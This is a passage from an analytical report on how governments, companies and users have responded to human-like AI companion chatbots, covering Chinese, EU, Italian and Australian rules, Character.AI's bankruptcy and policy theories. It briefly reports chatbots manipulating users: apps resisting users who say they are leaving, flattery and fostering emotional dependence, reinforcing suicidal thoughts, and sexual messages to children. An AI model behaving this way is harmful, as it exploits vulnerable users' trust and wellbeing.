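The measures cover services that simulate a person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve such interaction. The measures therefore cover a text-only "girlfriend" but not a booking agent with a warm voice and a first name. A general assistant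 that someone confides in every night is harder to classify. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the measures leave providers to judge for themselves what counts as sustained emotional interaction.

Providers may not cater excessively to users of any age, induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' real relationships, or design a service to replace real social contact. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI and end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave. Most of the apps that Rauh and colleagues audited resisted when testers said they were leaving for good, so apps like these would have trouble complying with that last duty.

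Users receive a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Just Security describes this as a rule for everyone, but Latham & Watkins lists it among the duties owed to users who show signs of dependence. The December draft clearly applied it to everyone.

The rules for minors are stricter. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or a virtual relative, even with a parent's permission. They need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. Providers must identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with time limits and reminders that the character isn't real. Parents must be able to see summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

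A provider must assess the safety of a companion service and file a report with the provincial regulator before launching it, after any major technical change, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report covers matters such as training data, how the provider handles users in crisis, and how long people of different ages use the service. The report has no separate heading for emotional dependence, as Just Security notes, so regulators would have to infer it from figures such as hours of use. Before listing a companion app, app stores must check that the provider has assessed it and filed the report.

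China's fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and the maximum is 200,000 yuan even if someone has been harmed. By comparison, New York's first companion law allows fines of up to $15,000 a day. The greater threat to a Chinese company is an order to stop the service or removal from the app stores.

### From the draft to the final text

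Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes a translation of the draft, which differs from the final text in several ways.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any "emotional interaction" with a simulated person | Only sustained emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
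| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent for all minors | Guardian's consent under 14 |
| Simulated relatives for older users | Banned | No ban, but guidance and risk warnings |
| Users who say they will harm themselves | A human operator takes over | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training AI on users' chats | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
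| Fines | No amounts given | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The CAC narrowed the scope and dropped or softened some of the most expensive duties. The change on training data probably helped companies most, since Geopolitechs had warned that requiring separate consent would make users' conversations almost impossible to obtain. Dropping the ban on simulated relatives for older people fits the government's policy of promoting AI companionship for the elderly. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, more than half of whom live without their children.

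But some provisions became stricter after consultation. The final text bans virtual partners for minors and prohibits inducing dependence more directly than the draft did. A forecaster who assumed that drafts always get milder would have been wrong about the provisions most focused on human-likeness.

### What the platforms removed

Three of China's largest AI apps responded by removing the characters that users had built on them. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen set their removals for 15 July. The apps kept their general assistants. Maynard explains in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that some English headlines suggested a retreat from AI agents because Chinese companies use the same word, *zhinengti*, for role-play characters and for software that carries out tasks.

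Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million. Those figures cover each whole app, and certainly fewer people were attached to a character, though Just Security puts their number in the millions. Users had ten days' notice. On the social platform Rednote, some mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners and trained for years to speak in that person's voice. Others were angry at losing what they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents of small children who used the characters heavily were relieved.

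The measures don't forbid adults to have virtual lovers, so the companies went further than they had to. They probably removed the characters because these were a side feature of a very large product, and keeping them would have exposed the whole app to assessments, age checks and possibly a suspension, under a definition that nobody had yet tested. The fines can't explain the decision. A company that sells only companionship can't drop its characters so easily.

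These removals also expose a flaw in the test for voluntary change set out at the start, which asks whether a law in force required the change. Yuanbao acted two weeks before the measures took effect, so its removal would misleadingly count as voluntary. If a company changes a product to prepare for a rule that a government has already issued, forecasters should record the change as an effect of the rule.

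ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where users chat with characters. According to Chinese media, Maoxiang already had its own review and anti-addiction system. But under its privacy policy of 15 July, the app only "may" require age verification, and turning on minor mode is largely left to the user or a guardian. Beijing Daily found just four characters in that mode: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. A child can avoid minor mode by registering with an adult's phone or ID number.

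Many smaller companion apps also kept running. Some attached users have presumably moved to them or to Maoxiang. If so, the removals affected which companion apps people use more than whether they use one. Neither the companies nor the CAC appears to have published figures since July that would confirm this, and no fine under the measures has been publicly reported. The available enforcement figures are older and come from a broader campaign, in which Shanghai's internet regulator reported removing more than 14,000 user-built chatbots that broke the rules.

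### Italy and Replika

Italy restricted a companion app more than three years before China did, using a general privacy law. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Drawing on press reports and its own tests, the Garante objected that Replika had no working age check and gave children unsuitable replies. It also argued that an app that affects a user's mood carries extra risks for people who are still growing up or emotionally fragile.

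In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data, had not properly informed users and had not verified their ages.

The 2023 order against Replika is a mixed case of regulatory backlash, because part of the complaint was about how a simulated friend affects vulnerable people. The 2025 fine is a privacy case, since the same findings could apply to a shopping site. Counting the fine as a penalty for human-like design wrongly attributes the order's reasoning to it.

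### The EU's KIDS Act proposal

The EU's AI Act does little to address users' attachment to AI companions. It bans some manipulative and exploitative practices, and Article 50 requires companions to disclose that they are AI. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate how chatbots relate to children.

According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), Article 14 of the proposal covers both AI companions and general conversational chatbots if minors can access them. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, unless safety requires it. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot could not switch it on automatically,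 display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

The memory rule resembles New York's limit on using a child's personal details from an earlier session. It would remove one feature that makes a chatbot seem like a friend, but memory can also protect children. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot has no record of them by morning, it may misinterpret what the child writes next. The safety exception is meant for such cases, though a provider can't always tell in advance which details will matter.

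The duty to avoid dependence is harder to apply, because providers must assess the risk before they release a product, and dependence takes weeks or months to develop. Each message may look harmless on its own, such as a bot telling a child it missed her. The same design may also affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old quite differently.

A company could use simulated conversations like those Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues ran to count how often a chatbot claims feelings or expresses attachment, but not to find out whether a child stops seeing her friends. For that, it would have to give the feature to some children for months and compare them with children who didn't have it, which would be hard to justify if it already suspected harm. Monitoring after launch would measure hours of use, but heavy use isn't the same as dependence, and the proposal exempts small firms from this monitoring.

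Providers would therefore probably comply by removing the features an inspector can see, such as "I missed you" messages, simulated hurt and long-term memory. Much of the chatbot's appeal might remain in its agreeable and sympathetic replies. These come partly from training, which, as Roeingh notes, Article 14 does not expressly address.

The KIDS Act is still a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the KIDS Act would become law in late 2029, though a bill about children may well move faster.

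### Australia's codes

In Australia, industry bodies write the codes that govern companion apps, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, approves and enforces them. Six of these codes took effect on 9 March 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025). Providers of companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must now confirm that users are adults before giving them access to that material, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. Asking users to tick a box saying they are adults is not enough. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

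The same codes apply to search engines and pornography sites, so under the search-box test they target content and age. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the code with the New York and California laws. The American laws define the systems they cover by whether they can provide companionship, while the Australian code defines them by whether they can produce harmful material. A bot that tells a lonely 13-year-old it loves her but avoids sexual and self-harm content could comply with the code. These codes should therefore not count as regulatory backlash, though people often list them among the world's companion rules.

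In October 2025, before the codes applied, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI asking how they protected children. Schools had reported 13-year-olds spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Companies that ignored the notices faced fines of up to A$825,000 a day.

eSafety summarised the companies' answers in March 2026. All four had relied mainly on users to state their own age, three did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm, and Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. By then Chub AI had withdrawn from Australia, Chai had put its characters behind a subscription, and Nomi had promised more age checks. Character.AI had introduced age checks and removed chat from its version for under-18s, but it was also facing American lawsuits, so the Australian notice may not have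 been the main reason for these changes.

The first enforcement under the new codes was against a "nudify" service, which makes fake sexual images of real people, rather than a companion app. On 19 May 2026 the Commissioner gave the service 14 days to introduce age checks. It and two related services then blocked Australian users, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. eSafety's list of actions up to 6 November, *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, does not identify a companion app, though the regulator withheld several names.

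Australia's newer Digital Duty of Care Act may regulate human-like design directly. Parliament passed the act, which covers AI chatbots, social media and games, on 25 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that fines can reach 5% of a company's global revenue. The House of Representatives had earlier added a clause on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and foster a child's dependence in place of human relationships. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the government accepted the clause after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of people who call a chatbot their best friend.

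The clause probably survived the deal that got the bill through the Senate, since the government supported the clause and the Greens, who made the deal, wanted a tougher law. If it did, the act is Australia's first binding restriction on human-like design. The act may not last, because the opposition has promised to repeal it if elected in 2028, and the American ambassador has objected to its cost for American companies.

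### Rules before launch and lawsuits after harm

These approaches differ in when a company has to deal with them and in whether they reach dependence at all.

| Route | When it applies | Emotional dependence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Before launch and as the service grows | Covered at any age | In force |
| EU KIDS Act | Before launch, then monitoring | Covered if minors can use the product | Proposed |
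| Australia's codes | While the service operates | Not covered | In force |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | While the service operates, with yearly risk assessments | Covered for children if the House clause survived | Passed |
| American lawsuits | After an alleged harm | Depends on the claim | No court has found a company liable for a death |

Rules that apply before launch can work very quickly. China's rules took effect 200 days after the draft was published, and three huge companies had complied by then. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI took about 15 months to reach a settlement. Unlike a rule, which also binds companies that nobody has sued, the settlement set no requirements for how other companies design their products.

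The disadvantage is that companies have to guess what the rule means, and cautious ones remove more than necessary, as adult users of the Chinese apps found. A lawsuit begins with a particular person, a record of conversations and an account of what went wrong, but only after the harm has occurred. Just Security prefers China's focus on dependence to the American focus on children and suicide, but argues that the US should not copy the Chinese system because its politics and speech protections are different.

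Like China, California and New York require safeguards before anyone is hurt, although their regulators don't review products in advance. China's pre-launch system can also miss products that are already popular abroad, since its measures probably don't cover services that a Chinese company offers only overseas. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) reports that Talkie, a companion app owned by the Chinese company MiniMax, had 11 million monthly users.

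In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie worldwide after journalists in Australia and Britain asked about sexual messages to children. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that Google still offered the app at the time. Talkie then blocked web users in Australia and the UK, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). Apple acted late, at its own discretion and because of sexual content, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat an affectionate companion without sexual content.

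### Whether restriction needs a death

The American laws followed the publicised deaths of two boys, which might suggest that such regulation requires a death. Fraser and colleagues likewise attribute the rapid regulation in Australia, California and New York to a series of tragedies.

Italy is the clearest counterexample, because its data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika in February 2023, before any death linked to a companion chatbot had become widely known.

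*Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China gave harm to minors and risks to health, in general terms, as its official reasons. Li Qiangzhi of a government-affiliated research institute, explaining the draft rules, cited the American lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and Italy's action against Replika. Neither pointed to a death in China. China evidently didn't need a tragedy at home to move toward restrictions, but tragedies abroad may have helped prompt them.

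Australia's codes grew out of a July 2024 directive, issued three months before Garcia's lawsuit made Sewell Setzer's death public. But that directive aimed to protect children from harmful material in general, and the focus on companions came later, when the American cases were well known. Evidence of harm from chatbots within Australia was limited when the codes arrived, according to Board Stewardship's *Australia Issues Legal Notices To AI Firms Under Online Safety Act*.

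A death does not guarantee strict rules either. In early 2023, a Belgian father died by suicide after a chatbot on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the version it adopted a year later required little more than disclosure from most companion apps. The Commission's proposal on dependence came more than three years after his death and would protect only minors.

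The countries that acted without a local death had regulators who already had the power to act. The Garante had privacy law, the CAC could issue rules without a vote in a legislature, and the eSafety Commissioner could demand codes from industry. The Federal Communications Commission's quick ruling on AI voices also relied on an existing statute. American states mostly had to pass new laws, and a named victim seems to help most with that. With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern, but forecasters have reason to check regulators' existing powers before concluding that a country without a local death is unlikely to act.

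## How users, buyers and investors react

Regulators can restrict products that customers love, so a tough law isn't evidence of a market backlash against human-like design. By December 2026, no major product had clearly suffered one. The closest case is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October, but the cost of running its chatbots probably hurt the company more than any dislike of them did.

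### Character.AI before the bankruptcy

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal that Futurism puts at $2.7 billion. Much of that money went to buying out the earlier investors, so they did well from human-like characters. The deal came two months before Megan Garcia's lawsuit, so it is little evidence of how investors saw the company afterwards.

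Without its founders, Character.AI gradually stopped developing its own models and adapted free, publicly available ones instead. This saved money, but Futurism argued that it undercut what had attracted the company's backers.

In October 2025 the company began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, and over the following months it ended their access. No law in force required this, so it counts as a voluntary change, although the company was facing lawsuits and investigations at the time.

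On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

### Costs and lawsuits

Character.AI described its problems differently to the public and to the court. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it put high costs first and said that possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had added to them.

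The table combines figures that Bot Mutiny and *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) report from a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The first two rows are averages calculated from eight-month totals.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
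| Revenue in August 2026, the highest on record | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss in August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Even in its best month, the company's revenue would not have covered its average computing bill. With salaries included, it would have lost about $4 million a month before any legal fees. The other $4–5 million of the monthly loss covered legal fees, marketing and all other expenses, so legal fees can account for at most about half of the loss. Koebler reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

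The lawsuits probably did more harm by driving away investors. Many AI companies lose money but survive by raising more or drawing on profits from another business. Character.AI had high costs and no other business, so it depended on outside money, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators deterred potential investors.

Even so, this doesn't meet the test for market backlash. No named investor is known to have refused to invest because the characters were too human. The loss of the founders, the borrowed models or the computing costs could also have put an investor off.

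Disney's behaviour suggests that a large company can fear the lawsuits against Character.AI without objecting to its technology. In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission. A year later, it agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but it did not bid for the app. It also hired Character.AI's previous chief executive before the company filed for bankruptcy. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could buy what it wanted without inheriting the legal claims.

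### Whether Character.AI's users left

Adams put Character.AI's monthly users at about 12 million. State attorneys general cited more than 20 million in a court filing two days after the bankruptcy began, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If the higher figure is older and both count users the same way, the app lost about 40% of its users, far more than the 10% needed for market backlash.

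But no survey or company data shows that users left because the characters were human-like. Character.AI shut minors out of its main feature, so some of the users it lost were probably teenagers who wanted to stay. It also introduced advertising and switched to cheaper models, which may have driven away adults.

Monthly subscription income rose over the same period, from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, even as the deaths and lawsuits became widely known. Advertising income grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months. According to the declaration, active users spent an average of two hours a day on the app, though Rijo notes that this average may date from before the ban on minors. These figures suggest that users did not revolt against human-like characters.

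### The December auction

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November, won the bidding for the app. It opened the bidding at $10 million and at first kept its backer secret, but the judge made Character.AI identify the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the winning bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Press reports gave $24.7 million, which is the cash alone, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The non-cash items are therefore worth a little over $7 million, though neither account lists them. The cash figure is better for comparisons because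 it doesn't depend on how the parties value those items. Neither figure includes Disney's $20 million, which is a separate deal.

The two buyers together agreed to pay about $45 million in cash, plus non-cash items, for parts of a company that investors had valued at $1 billion three years earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2023 company had its founders and its own models and had not yet licensed its technology to Google. At least two bidders evidently still wanted the companion app despite its notoriety, since the auction more than doubled the opening cash offer and a second firm, Immersive Holdings, agreed to buy the app if the first sale falls through.

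The attorneys general were more concerned about the users' conversations. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. These included effective age checks, no training of AI on chats beyond what users had agreed to, and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The draft contract published in November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Later that month, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale.

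The winning bid excludes the accounts and data of under-18s from the sale. This meets part of the states' concern, but a child who gave a false age may still count as an adult. The users of 2.1 million American accounts had said they were under 18, and the true number of children is probably higher. The judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, so the buyer's duties to users could still change.

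Most of the states' conditions concern privacy and age, so they are weak evidence of opposition to human-like design. But the design helped create the privacy problem, because people confide more readily in a sympathetic character than in a search engine. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) notes that the company had collected private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. Such records make a failed companion company unusually difficult to sell.

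### When companies remove human-like features

Users have protested more visibly when companies made chatbots less human. In February 2023, within days of the Italian order against Replika, the app's maker, Luka, blocked the erotic role-play that many subscribers had paid for. Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers at the time, according to Reuters. Users complained that their companions had turned cold, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

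Users have complained both about flattery from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its warm manner, and about losing access to it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model too flattering, one of the few cases of ordinary users objecting to an ingratiating chatbot. That August, users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and about a day later the company promised to bring the old model back for paying customers.

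In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company did not back down. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied 1,506 of the highest-ranked posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners. Coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main themes. Some members wore wedding rings to mark their relationships. Popular posts in such a community can illustrate strong reactions among attached users, but they don't measure how common such attachment is.

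Although these protests don't count as market backlash, they matter to a company that expects regulation, since it can lose customers by removing a feature early. How much it loses depends on how much of its income comes from attached users. Luka gave in to the protests after about seven weeks because intimacy was a large part of what it sold. OpenAI risked little income by disappointing a tiny share of its users, as did the Chinese companies that removed characters from their general assistants.

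### The Friend pendant

Friend, an American start-up, sells a $129 pendant that listens throughout its wearer's day and sends comments by text message. In September 2025 it began an advertising campaign in the New York subway that cost more than $1 million, with thousands of posters promoting the pendant as a companion. Some people wrote on the posters that AI was not their friend and that passers-by should find real friends. Others called the device surveillance. The founder, Avi Schiffmann, said he had expected this and had left white space on the posters for people to write on.

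Press reports that autumn put total sales at about 3,100 pendants and revenue at roughly $350,000, about a third of what the posters cost. Those are poor sales for such a well-known product. But Friend had few customers before the campaign, so the graffiti had no established business to damage. Many people may also not have wanted to wear a microphone around their necks. The publicity may even have helped sales.

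The graffiti doesn't count as an outcry either. National news organisations covered it, but no legislator, regulator or established campaign group is known to have called for action against the pendant in response. Vandalism is also a poor guide to demand, because people who deface a product's posters were probably never going to buy it.

### Anger at customer-service bots

Experiments give better evidence that human-like design can sometimes reduce customers' goodwill towards a company. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz, Hadi and Stephen, 2022) combines an analysis of almost 35,000 chat sessions at an international telecoms company with four experiments. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again when the bot was more human-like. Customers who weren't angry showed no such effect.

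The researchers think a name and a face lead people to expect a more capable bot. When it then fails to fix the problem, angry customers blame it more than they would an obvious machine. This suggests that firms should keep their complaints bots plain, or tell customers at the start what the bot can't do. If the researchers are right, the effect should also shrink as bots get better at solving problems, and the bots in the study were far weaker than today's.

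Later studies had similar results, but not all of them concern human-likeness. In three laboratory experiments, Han, Yin and Zhang (2023) found that cheerful language improved customers' opinion of the service less when it came from a bot than when it came from a human. Castelo and colleagues (2023) found that people rated identical service lower if a bot provided it, because they assumed that the company was cutting costs at their expense. A discount removed this difference. Removing the bot's name and avatar presumably wouldn't stop customers from suspecting this kind of cost-cutting.

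Some newer results favour human-like design, including the Chinese truck-driver experiment described earlier. But those drivers were being offered work, whereas the telecoms customers often had a problem. Human-like design seems riskiest where customers are already upset, and a company can fix that problem by changing one bot.

### Business customers, partners and insurers

In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. The Swedish payments firm Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both retreated from automation in 2025, though neither complained that its bot was too human. Klarna began hiring human agents again after its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality. Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 job cuts when its new voice bot failed to reduce calls as expected.

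The clearest refusals on those grounds came from Hollywood. In September 2025 the creator of Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", said that talent agencies were interested in representing her. Actors objected, and executives at two major agencies, WME and Gersh, said publicly that they would not sign her. But the agencies were turning down new business, not ending an existing contract, and they also had to keep their human actors happy. No buyer of chatbots or phone agents is known to have made a comparable refusal.

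App stores and suppliers that have dropped a product have generally objected to its content rather than its human-like design. Apple removed the companion app Talkie over sexual messages. In November 2025 OpenAI cut off FoloToy, which had used its models in a talking teddy bear, after a consumer group found that the toy would discuss sexual subjects and where to find knives. A search engine could attract the same complaints, and an affectionate bear that avoided these topics might well have kept its supplier.

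Insurers are starting to exclude AI more broadly. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. These exclusions apply to invoice-summarising tools as well as companion chatbots. They could hurt companies that make AI companions more, because those companies face more lawsuits, but no insurer is known to have excluded a product specifically for seeming human.

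### Growth in use, and whether there has been a backlash

Use of conversational assistants grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, while ChatGPT had just over 800 million in October 2025. The two figures may not cover the same products, but the difference is large enough that users do not appear to be leaving. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

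People are also giving AI more personal roles. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's personal agent, Muse, within about six weeks. Some of them may not have kept using it, and Meta has an interest in making the figure look good. In December, OpenAI extended its personal agents, Dots, to its $20-a-month subscribers.

Most people probably use AI assistants because they are useful, and may tolerate the human-like parts or hardly notice them. The growth in use shows that these parts have not put off a very large number of people, but it doesn't prove that people want human-likeness.

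By the test set out at the start, no major product has yet suffered a market backlash. Character.AI comes closest, because its user numbers may have fallen sharply and investors stayed away, but the available evidence doesn't show that human-like design was a main reason for either. Smaller cases may have gone unrecorded, since a hospital that rejects a voice agent has little reason to announce it. User figures also leave out people who never signed up because they disliked the idea of a machine friend. If there are many of them, companies would see slower growth in new users long before existing customers left.

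## Why enthusiasm and restriction alternate

Enthusiasm for chatbots and restrictions on them have recently grown together. While ten American states were passing their first companion-chatbot laws in 2026, ChatGPT and its rivals gained hundreds of millions of users. Public and official attention is less steady than use, and political scientists have several explanations of how it builds, fades and sometimes leads to a law. Most of these explanations are older than chatbots, so nobody designed them to fit these cases. But a forecaster who uses one needs to know what result would count against it.

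### Attention that fades and rules that stay

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first, mainly experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually learn that the solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and their attention moves to a newer problem. The old one then gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

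Downs expected this pattern for problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves. Companion chatbots fit fairly well, although lawsuits keep producing dramatic stories about them. The prediction would be wrong if public concern stayed high for years after the rules began to burden ordinary adults. It is too early to tell because New York's age checks, which will inconvenience many adults, don't start until January 2027.

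*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examines whether government activity falls when public interest fades. It counts 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak in public concern. But activity didn't return to its old level. In five areas, including defence and welfare, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Organisations are only a rough stand-in for laws, but if chatbot rules behave similarly, most will outlast the public concern that prompted them, and later legislators will spend more of their time amending and replacing them.

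### Brief openings and sudden bursts

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why alarm so often produces no law. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, problems, policy proposals and politics run as three separate streams. Specialists develop proposals, often years before there is demand for them. An event makes a problem urgent, and an election or a change in public mood gives politicians a motive to act. Occasionally these coincide and open a brief "policy window" in which an advocate can attach a waiting proposal to the problem. If Kingdon is right, legislatures should seldom write a major restriction from scratch in the weeks after a scandal.

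Almost any outcome can seem to confirm Kingdon's theory. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, notes that Kingdon's flexible concepts suit most contexts and calls this a weakness as well as a strength. The NO FAKES Act addresses a recognised problem, cloned voices, and has a finished text and sponsors from both parties, yet it still isn't law. A defender of Kingdon could answer that the politics weren't ready, because one senator objected. Forecasters can avoid such after-the-fact explanations only by writing down before the vote what would count as ready.

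A problem can also reach the agenda without a policy being adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as choosing one idea over its competitors. Congress has several competing bills on children and chatbots, which shows that the issue has plenty of attention, but having so many may make it harder to pass any of them.

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones explain why policy can stay nearly the same for decades and then change a great deal at once. In quiet periods, a small group of specialists controls an issue, helped by its favourable public image. Pressure from one side provokes resistance from the other, which they compare to a thermostat. This stability ends when people start to judge the issue by a different aspect, or when a new "venue", such as a court or a state legislature, takes it up. Politicians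 then copy one another, and each change makes the next more likely. In the tobacco settlement, for example, most of the action followed from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general had promoted and others copied.

If this account is right, restrictions should come in clusters after a change of image or venue, and a steady trickle of rules would be evidence against it. Baumgartner and Jones don't offer a way to predict when a burst will start, because the events that trigger one can be close to random.

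### Shocks and imitation

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". Such events are sudden and fairly rare, and they cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible. They affect a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Groups that want change then cite the event as evidence, defenders of existing policy have to explain it away, and legislators take up proposals they had ignored. The effect depends a good deal on whether organised groups are ready to exploit the event.

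Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because many lead to no policy change. A researcher can therefore test the idea by listing the events before knowing what followed, then checking whether new rules were more common after them than at other times. Sewell Setzer's death doesn't quite meet the definition, because the public learned of it only months later, through his mother's lawsuit.

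Research on policy diffusion explains how one government's action affects others. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied smoking restrictions in American cities and separated four processes: learning from earlier adopters, imitating larger cities, competing with nearby ones, and coercion by the state government. In the first two, an early law makes later ones more likely and gives them something to copy, so later laws should resemble earlier ones. Neighbouring governments often influence adoption too, as Berry and Berry (1990) found for state lotteries.

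The wording of the companion-chatbot laws suggests that states copied one another. Five states use the same broad definition of a chatbot, and eleven of the twelve use the same three-hour interval for reminders. Geography explains much less. Of the ten states that acted in 2026, only Oregon and Connecticut share a land border with California or New York, which acted first, and Georgia and Hawaii border none of the other eleven. News of the same lawsuits also reached every state at once, so many of them might have acted in 2026 even without another state's example. Either way, the twelve laws are much weaker evidence than twelve independent decisions would be.

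### Panics that start over

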